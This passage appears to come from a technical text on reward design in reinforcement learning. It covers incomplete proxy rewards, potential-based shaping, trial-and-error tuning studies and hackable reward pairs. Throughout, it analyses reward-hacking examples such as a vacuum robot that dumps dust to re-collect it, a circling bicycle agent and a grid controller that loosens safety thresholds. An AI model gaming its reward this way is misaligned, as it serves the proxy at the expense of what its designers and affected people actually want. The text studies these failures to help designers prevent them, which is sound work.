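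The proof reuses the idea behind Theorem 1. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so the proxy reaches a maximum among the acceptable states. From there, the robot can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one. A robot that keeps optimising must eventually exceed that maximum, and any state where it does so is unacceptable to the person.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the loss as arbitrarily large, but the attributes' floors have to be low enough for the chosen level of utility. Once the floors are fixed, utility cannot fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. The condition is also necessary, but only in the sense that without it, a robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level, though other incomplete proxies could still be ruinous.

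Since compactness is hard to check directly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, or ∂U/∂s divided by ∂C/∂s, where U is utility, C is resource use and s is the attribute. The set is compact if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero.
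- Utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Raising an attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate.

### A recommendation system with four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends content to users. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only ad revenue and engagement quality, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

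For illustration, suppose that no attribute can be negative and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that it wastes no resources, raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the other two together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
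| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Until the system reaches it, the proxy and utility rise together, and the proxy makes about two thirds of its total gain. A designer who tested the system only during this stretch would conclude that the proxy worked well. Early improvement is therefore no evidence that further optimisation is safe. By the time the proxy reaches 14, utility has fallen back to its starting value, and it falls by nearly 2 more units as the proxy gains its last 0.14. In a training log, the almost flat proxy at this point would look like ordinary convergence.

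The early gains come from the starting point. An attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue starts at 1 and diversity at 7, so their initial sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/14. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 5, and after that diversity is the better use of resources. If the designer had rewarded diversity and well-being from the same start, utility would have fallen immediately.

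Optimising the sum of any two attributes ends with a utility of 14.1, wherever the system starts. A system that started at (1, 1, 3, 3), with a utility of 8 and unused resources, would therefore end with a higher utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources, so the robot gains nothing by doing it. The example shows utility rising and then falling, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem.

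### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that the attributes compete for resources. If a vase is on a robot's shortest path, keeping it intact slows the robot down. A vase in another room doesn't affect the robot's speed, so a reward for speed gives the robot no reason to break it. The reward can also improve some omitted attributes. A car rewarded for saving fuel will tend to accelerate gently, which is also more comfortable for passengers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a related model and conclude that this kind of overlap reduces the neglect of omitted attributes but doesn't eliminate it as long as some of them are imperfectly correlated with everything in the reward.

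Without diminishing returns, the outcome depends on which attribute the designer rewards. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10, and utility is twice the first plus the second. Moving a unit from the second to the first always raises utility by 1, so rewarding the first is harmless however long the robot optimises. Rewarding the second lowers utility until none of the first is left. Skalse and colleagues describe Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as applying only when marginal utility decreases and opportunity cost increases, but the theorem can hold with either one. In the recommendation example, each extra unit of an attribute adds the same utility but takes more resources than the last.

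An omitted attribute does limited damage if it cannot fall far. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the recommendation system would finish with a utility of about 19.7, up from 16. With a floor of 1 it would finish at exactly 16, so any higher floor would leave the designer better off than at the start, even after the system fully optimised a proxy that ignores half of what matters.

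A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer objected that the paper, which the conference accepted, assumes without justification that utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. The objection is fair for an attribute like room temperature, where more is not always better. A designer could replace temperature with closeness to a target, but closeness has a maximum, and the model assumes that each attribute can always yield more utility.

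Rewards can also have targets. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that Russell's warning is probably right when optimisation pushes the rewarded variables to unusual values, but may not be when they only need to reach plausible ones. In the recommendation example, a proxy that stopped increasing at 10 would let the system stop at the best state. But it would give the same score to a state with the same revenue and engagement but no diversity, so it would not protect diversity either.

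Real training rarely reaches the highest possible proxy value. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that limited models, limited data and imperfect optimisation all make a trained system fall short of its objective. In the example, falling short could leave the system at its best state or well past it. They also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy starts to do harm. This is plausible in the example, since finding that point requires the table's utility column, which a real designer doesn't have. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation.

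### Partial neglect and the cost of a complete list

Wang and Huang's agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the designer evaluates. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, it responds to the designer's true objective as well as to the evaluation. The evaluation's influence is λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the true objective's influence is 1 − λ. Suppose that two dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation gives one its correct weight of 1 and ignores the other, and λ is 0.8. The agent then behaves as if the weights were 1 and 0.2. If quality in each dimension is the square root of effort, the agent spends about 4 percent of its effort on the ignored dimension, when the ideal is half. A robot trained only on a hand-written reward has nothing else to learn from, so its λ is probably close to 1 and it puts almost no effort into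 the ignored dimension.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural consequence of any finite evaluation, not a bug that designers can correct. Their proof shows only that the agent does worse than it would with the best possible division of effort. By that standard, even a rise in utility from 16 to 19.5 in the recommendation example would count as reward hacking.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe. They acknowledge that most recorded reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their model, each possible outcome has an independent random value to the designer, and the agent knows its environment perfectly.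 They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer, and the second is 1 divided by the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. When this chance is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes because most of them will be unattainable.

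This minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose the best outcomes are worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an agent that optimises an unrelated reward achieves about 0.01 after allowing for variation. If the chance of attaining an outcome is at most one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are, and an outcome can take terabytes to describe without being correspondingly rare.

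The assumption of independent values is also strong, because an agent that learned that one broken vase is bad would learn nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the designer would still need very many groups. This is a reason to doubt that any feature list is complete, but it doesn't show that a particular robot with limited abilities needs a complete one.

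### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can be useful if the robot limits its impact or the person can change the proxy over time. For these results they also assume that the returns to each attribute never increase.

Limiting impact means the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy also values the remaining attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot could do nothing useful, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it could raise revenue and engagement to 5 each and reach the best state.

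It is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has listed. One approach is to penalise any change to the world, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, caution that such penalties share some potential problems with shaping rewards. For example, the penalty could discourage a cleaning robot from cleaning, because cleaning changes the floor.

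If the person can change the proxy, they inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Inspections alone don't prevent a loss, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between them. Without further assumptions, only switching the robot off immediately rules out a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for a rewarded one. The person always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Each gain in the proxy then raises utility, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between inspections and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to update the proxy.

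In the recommendation example, the person would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop. If one inspection came when revenue was 4 and the next when it was 6, utility would have risen from 19.7 to 20 and then fallen to 19.5 between them.

The method can also get stuck before reaching the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), the first three attributes are equally sensitive, so the person has no clear pair to reward, and progress stops at a utility of 19.2. Combining the two remedies solves this. The person rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best state, but the combined method requires the assumptions of both remedies.

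Updating the proxy also requires the designer to know how sensitive every attribute is, including those the proxy leaves out. This is realistic for something like community well-being, which the designer cares about but can't easily measure. Updating does little for attributes nobody has thought of. The engineer who built detectors for grass and dirt could not have ranked the importance of avoiding lava until she knew the robot might encounter it.

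### Auditing a feature list

These results suggest three questions to ask about anything a reward leaves out: whether someone values it, whether it shares a resource with a rewarded feature, and how low it could go.

The audit starts with a list of what people value, whether or not it is easy to measure. For autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They also list the people whose interests count, including passengers, pedestrians, local residents and regulators. Common measures cover only a small part of this. Miles per collision, for instance, covers two of the eight items.

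For each item missing from the reward, the designer then asks what the agent could take from it to improve a rewarded feature. The resource might be time, space, energy, money or a safety margin. Marklund and colleagues imagine a program that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the program loosens the safety thresholds. This reduces outages but uses up a safety margin that isn't part of the reward.

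Finally, the designer estimates how low the omitted item could fall and how much harm that would do. In the grid example, the harm would be a catastrophic blackout. The table applies the audit to an invented driving reward that counts only distance covered per hour and collisions.

| Missing from the reward | How the car could trade it for distance | How bad it could get | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
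| Passenger comfort | Accelerate and corner harder | Sick or injured passengers | Penalise sudden changes in acceleration |
| Speed limits | Drive faster | The car's top speed | Limit the speed in software |
| Fuel | Drive faster | A modest extra cost per trip | Subtract the cost of the fuel |
| Other drivers' time | Cut into queues | Long delays for others | Have people review recorded drives |
| Clean seats | No obvious way | Unaffected by driving style | Leave it out |

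A speed limit in software makes the worst possible behaviour less bad, even if the reward doesn't account for speeding. It is probably the better choice when the worst case is severe and a simple rule can prevent it. Adding a feature to the reward suits cases where some trade-off is acceptable, but the new feature can overlap with an old one. Knox and colleagues give the example of penalising both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Dropping the collision penalty would leave out injuries, while dropping the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear.

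As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that the details a designer omits from the reward should together matter less than any single detail it includes. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two of the rooms doesn't conflict with the true reward, but rewarding it for only one does, because the robot then prefers cleaning that room to cleaning the other two. The rule is useful as a first check, but it comes from a very simple case, and most pairs of rewards are hackable under the paper's strict definition.

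The audit can only include items that someone names, although an agent can sometimes learn about missing features from people later. The designer should repeat the audit whenever the agent gains a new tool or action, because attributes that did not compete before may start to. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of tool pairs interact in ways that need their own evaluation. Five tools make 10 pairs and ten tools make 45, so the number of checks can grow much faster than the number of tools.

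## Setting weights and adding intermediate rewards

After choosing the features, the designer must set their weights and decide whether to reward only the finished task or also progress towards it. Rewarding only the finished task usually stays closest to what the designer wants, but the agent may never earn that reward by chance, as with Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm. *Shaping*, a university lecture (Parr, 2024), compares the problem to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. An owner who saves the treat for a complete delivery may never give one, so the owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up.

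Shaping rewards do the same for a learning agent. The risk is that the agent keeps collecting them and never finishes the task.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured circling.

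A simplified version of their reward shows why. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. On a circle of radius R, it gets 2R metres closer during one half of each 2πR-metre lap, so it earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight earns 1 per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, circling has earned more in total after about 3.1 kilometres. A bonus of 1,000 for arriving would only increase that distance to 6.3 kilometres.

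The soccer case is less well documented. In Parr's account, a designer wants a robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention this story, although people often connect the two. The paper describes a scoring scheme under which such behaviour would be nearly worthless.

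Andre and Teller evolved programs for a team of eleven simulated players. In a longer version of the paper they call scoring even one goal a "needle in a haystack search problem" for a program that starts from scratch, so they gave credit for lesser achievements too. They kept the credit for each achievement within a fixed limit:

| What the scheme measures | Most it can change a player's score |
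|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball when it is within reach | 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball in the opponents' half | 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 1 |
| Each goal, up to ten | 1 |
| A draw instead of a loss | 10 |
| A win instead of a draw | 20 |

Once a player has turned and run, everything else it can do short of scoring is worth at most 0.111 in total, so it can't match the reward for a goal by touching the ball repeatedly. Without a limit, small weights give much less protection. If a touch earned 0.1 and a goal earned 10, a robot that touched the ball once a second would earn as much in ten minutes as it would from six goals.

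The evolved team won one game, drew one and lost one at RoboCup-98, where 17 teams placed above it, a respectable result for a largely machine-learned team. Andre and Teller did not compare their capped scheme with an uncapped one. The scheme also suits evolution better than reinforcement learning. Evolution compares whole games, but a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward step by step and would have to keep track of how much it had already collected to predict a capped reward.

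### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that needs no cap. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. (Φ is a single number and not the feature vector φ, although a designer can compute it from features.) When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

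F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays the gain back if it returns. Over an episode of T steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), a path that ends where it began earns no net shaping reward. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, then on each lap the circling bicycle loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gains riding toward it.

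With discounting, the agent can gain or lose a little shaping reward in a single loop, but it still cannot change the long-run total. As long as the potentials stay within fixed bounds, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the episode continues, so the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect where the episode starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. This gives the theorem that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

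The usual proof uses the value of single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the reward for the step and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

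This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) adds that the same subtraction holds for any fixed policy. A policy slightly worse than optimal is therefore worse by the same margin with or without shaping.

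Klassen illustrates the difference with four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward between positions, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can step forward and back indefinitely and gain 1 each time. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. Stepping forward and back then gives a total of −2, the same as before shaping.

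Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state where rewards stop, and that this state have zero potential. Otherwise the total includes the term Φ(s_T), which depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, extends the result to episodes of fixed length, with potentials that may change from step to step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward that depends only on the states and the action, but lacks the potential form, changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who doesn't know more about the environment therefore needs the potential form to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A shaping reward of another form may still be harmless in the environment where the designer uses it.

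The best potential for a state would be the return that an optimal policy can still earn from there. A designer who needs to train an agent usually won't know that return, but can use a rough estimate. One of Ng and colleagues' test problems was a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent 10 squares from the goal needs roughly 10/0.8, or 12.5, steps to get there, so its potential is −12.5. According to Parr, a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration but does not change the optimal policy. He also notes that adding a potential Φ has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ, which helps explain why the optimal policy stays the same.

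### The vacuum robot with a potential

The vacuum robot described earlier earned 1 for each unit of dust it collected, so it gained by dumping dust and collecting it again. Suppose the designer replaces this reward with a potential-based one, in which Φ is minus the number of units on the floor and there is no discounting. The robot now earns 1 for each unit it collects and loses 1 for each unit it dumps. The tidy robot collects 10 units and earns 10. The robot that dumps dust collects 30 units and dumps 20, so it also earns 10.

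| Policy | Reward for collecting | Potential-based reward | Both added together | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect everything, then stop | 10 | 10 | 20 | −45 |
| Collect everything, then dump and re-collect one unit | 30 | 10 | 40 | −65 |
| Collect and dump for 40 steps, then collect everything | 30 | 10 | 40 | −425 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −500 |

Dumping dust now neither raises nor lowers the robot's total reward. The total depends only on how much dust was on the floor at the start and at the end, so it is the same whether the floor was clean or dirty for 40 steps in between.

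The idle robot receives less reward than the others only because the episode stops with 10 units still on the floor. If the designer follows the theorem and sets the potential of the end state to zero, the idle robot's potential rises from −10 to 0 on the last transition. This gives it a reward of 10, so all four policies tie. The theorem guarantees this tie because shaping does not change how policies rank, and they were all equally good once the designer removed the reward for collecting and put nothing in its place. Without the final reward of 10, the designer has in effect written a new base reward for how clean the floor is at the end.

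The fourth column adds the potential-based reward to the reward for collecting. The robot that dumps dust still scores 20 more than the tidy one. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy under the base reward unchanged, so it can't correct a mistake in the base reward. To keep the floor clean, the designer has to change the base reward, for example by penalizing dust on the floor at every step.

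The same limit applies to the CoastRunners boat. If finishing the race were the base reward and the targets only guided learning, using a potential for that guidance would remove the extra reward from circling. If the game's score is the base reward, circling is the best policy and would remain so after adding a potential.

### Shaping rewards that only resemble the formula

Practical rewards often follow the formula only loosely. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), even though the agent discounts its rewards. A step that raises the potential by x, followed by a step back, then earns x − γx. With γ = 0.99, this is 1 percent of x per loop, and endless looping earns a discounted total of about half of x. This gain is small, but it could matter if the base reward is rare or far away.

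Popov and colleagues' reward for stacking bricks departs further from the formula because the arm receives it for being in a good state, not for reaching one. The arm received at least 0.25 at every step while it held a brick in the air. With a potential of 0.25 for a held brick and no discounting, it would receive 0.25 once, when it lifted the brick, and lose it again if it dropped the brick.

*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) applies a distance-based reward to a real soccer robot. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal, and it normally loses reward when its distance to the ball grows. These progress terms count only while the robot is tracking the ball continuously, because a bad estimate of the ball's position could otherwise produce reward without real progress. The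 researchers also suspend the term for approaching the ball after a successful dribble, when the ball rolls towards the goal and away from the robot, so that the robot isn't penalized for a good kick.

Both exceptions are sensible, but under either one, the rewards for approaching the ball and the penalties for moving away no longer fully cancel. A robot could back away while the ball is out of view, without being penalized for the added distance, and then earn reward for approaching it again. To discourage this, a separate penalty grows with the time since the robot last saw the ball, levelling off after half a second. Whether this penalty outweighs the gain depends on the weights, so the designer still has to tune them. The robot also receives a bonus of 10 when it estimates that the ball has crossed the goal line, but this estimate can register goals that never happened. The researchers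 therefore counted physical goals separately from the training reward.

### Tuning by hand

Designers mostly set weights by watching what goes wrong and adjusting the numbers. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a competition in which simulated skeletons had to walk at a requested velocity, documents a clear example. The original reward had a very low penalty for not moving, and one entry's agents stood still. The entrants multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative, while the reward for moving at the correct velocity remained 10.

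They then added penalties for straight knees, legs that pointed sideways, a pelvis or feet turned away from the direction of travel, and crossed legs. They used only penalties because, in trials with positive rewards, the agent would "optimize towards fake rewards". Subtracting a penalty can't raise a reward, so an agent with a high score after the penalties must also have a high score without them. With bonuses, a high score could come from the bonuses alone. But penalties can still rule out the best way of walking, and they can encourage the agent to end an episode early. If falling over ends the episode and every upright step has a negative reward, an agent that can't yet walk does best by falling at once.

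Sometimes no fixed set of weights works, because the right trade-off changes during the task. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) trains a humanoid robot both to kick a ball, which speeds the ball up, and to trap it, which slows it down. The reward switches terms on and off so that only those for the active skill count. The weights within each skill still look hand-picked, since they are round numbers such as 1.0 for lining up the body with the ball and 2.0 for standing still on command.

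Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, say that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in reinforcement learning, and warn that a naive reward can conflict with the desired behaviour unless it is tuned properly. But tuning brings its own problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same practice in every publication in their review of driving rewards. Booth and colleagues then observed people designing rewards this way.

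### An experiment with 30 designers

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for one small task, and had to train at least three agents. They talked aloud while they worked. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

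In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it has to go back to the water to drink. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 one.

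The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so the designers in effect had four features and only had to choose the weights. The right weights were among their options, and every available algorithm could learn from them.

| State | True reward | Participant P23 | Participant P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
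| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even so, 97 percent of the participants added some shaping. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 93 percent tried at least two. Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's performance with that of a policy computed from the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to equally good behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, encoded the wrong task.

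P25's agent would earn the most by staying at the water and drinking forever, since it gets 0.3 per step there without the risk of getting thirsty on a long walk. P23's reward works when the corners are adjacent, but not when the food and water are far apart. Staying at the water earns close to 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step when they are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 when they are nine steps apart, because the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food on most trips. Staying at the water then earns more. P23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea for this reason, but still ended up with one.

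The transcripts suggest how this happens. 83 percent of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so they gave it a higher number. That would be fair for grading a single moment, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a mediocre state that it can occupy for 200 steps can be worth more than a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit a state.

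Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. The researchers retrained agents on each person's rewards with three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) and counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one the person had rejected did clearly better with at least one of the three. P20, for example, rejected a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN, and submitted one that produced 1,031.

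This number is weaker evidence than the 53 percent. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode, and a reward had to meet it with only one of three algorithms. The test also left out each participant's chosen algorithm and settings. It therefore shows that people often passed over a better reward, but not that they did so because the worse one suited their set-up.

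The experiment is also limited to one toy task, and most of the participants were students working under time pressure. Their pay depended on success accumulated over training, which favours fast learning and so gave them a reason to add shaping. On the other hand, a real designer has more features to weigh and no true reward to compare against.

### When the training set-up changes

Booth and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting in separate experiments that changed one setting at a time. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, using a standard algorithm called Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07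 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so a reward's rank in one set-up barely helped predict its rank in another.

Booth and colleagues compared how different algorithms ranked 107 rewards written by participants. Only PPO and A2C agreed to any noticeable degree, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.25. Agents trained on one of the rewards averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

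Changing the algorithm affects whether the agent finds the best policy under a reward, but changing the discount factor or episode length can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive 0.5 per step, or take 10 steps without reward to a place where it receives 1 per step from then on. In an endless task with discount factor γ, staying is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and moving is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so moving is better only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5. This is true at γ = 0.99, where γ¹⁰ is 0.90, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is 0.35. Without discounting, the better choice depends on the episode length. Moving yields 190 against 100 for staying over 200 steps, but 5 against 7.5 over 15 steps. A designer who tuned the 0.5 on 200-step episodes and then shortened them to 15 steps to save computing time would get an agent that never moves, even though the reward hadn't changed.

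Even adding a constant to every reward is safe only in some set-ups. The best reward in the test with γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step, which is the true reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 does not change the ranking of policies in Hungry Thirsty, because every episode lasts 200 steps. If the agent could end the episode early, the subtraction would give it a small reason to do so.

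Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define one reward that states the task and another that they treat as a setting of the learning algorithm. They can then adjust the second freely when the algorithm changes, and judge every agent by the first. This also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, since otherwise an algorithm may look better only because someone tuned the reward for it.

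### Letting a program choose the weights

A program, rather than a person, can tune the weights. Booth and colleagues mention AutoRL, a line of research that treats the reward as something else to optimise, sometimes with an evolutionary method. The program proposes weights, trains an agent on them, scores the agent, and uses the scores to propose better weights. The scores have to come from a separate measure of success, because if the program scored each agent by its training reward, it could raise the scores just by multiplying all the weights by ten.

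The test of 5,196 rewards was in effect an exhaustive search of this kind, with steps without hunger as the separate measure. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward matched the true reward, apart from the scale and the constant. At 0.5, the best reward instead gave −1 for hunger, 0 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. AutoRL methods usually fix the reward first and then tune other choices, such as the design of the neural network. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that it may be better to search for both together, since the best reward can change with any of the other choices.

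Such a search can take a lot of computing, even for a small task. Booth and colleagues used a task with four features on a tiny grid. With the deep learning algorithms, training one agent took 3 to 11 minutes, so running all 5,196 rewards ten times would have taken 108 to 397 days of computing for each algorithm. They therefore cut the list to 107.

An automated search also optimizes the separate measure of success, keeping whichever weights raise it most. A search that used the CoastRunners score as this measure would keep the weights that sent the boat to the lagoon. This would happen whether an evolutionary method or a language model had written the candidate rewards.

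## Checking a reward before training on it

Tuning a reward by trial and error means training an agent on every candidate reward. A designer can catch some mistakes earlier by checking whether the reward ranks possible behaviours as a person would. The check takes no training, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of learning algorithm.

### Hackable rewards in a three-room house

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either reward does not count as a conflict. Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are compared.

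Their three-room cleaning robot has eight policies, one for each combination of rooms it could clean, and a policy's return is the sum of the values of the rooms cleaned. Suppose the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1), and the designer considers two proxies that leave out some of the rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | True return (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
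| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), policies that earn 0 have a true return of at most 1, those that earn 1 have a true return of 1 or 2, and those that earn 2 have a true return of 2 or 3. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return therefore never lowers the true return, so the pair is unhackable. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together.

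A proxy can also include every room but assign them all the same value. If the true values are (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1), which counts the rooms cleaned, is unhackable because the best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair is worth 2.5. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, but the proxy ranks the pair higher. This conflict occurs whenever the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

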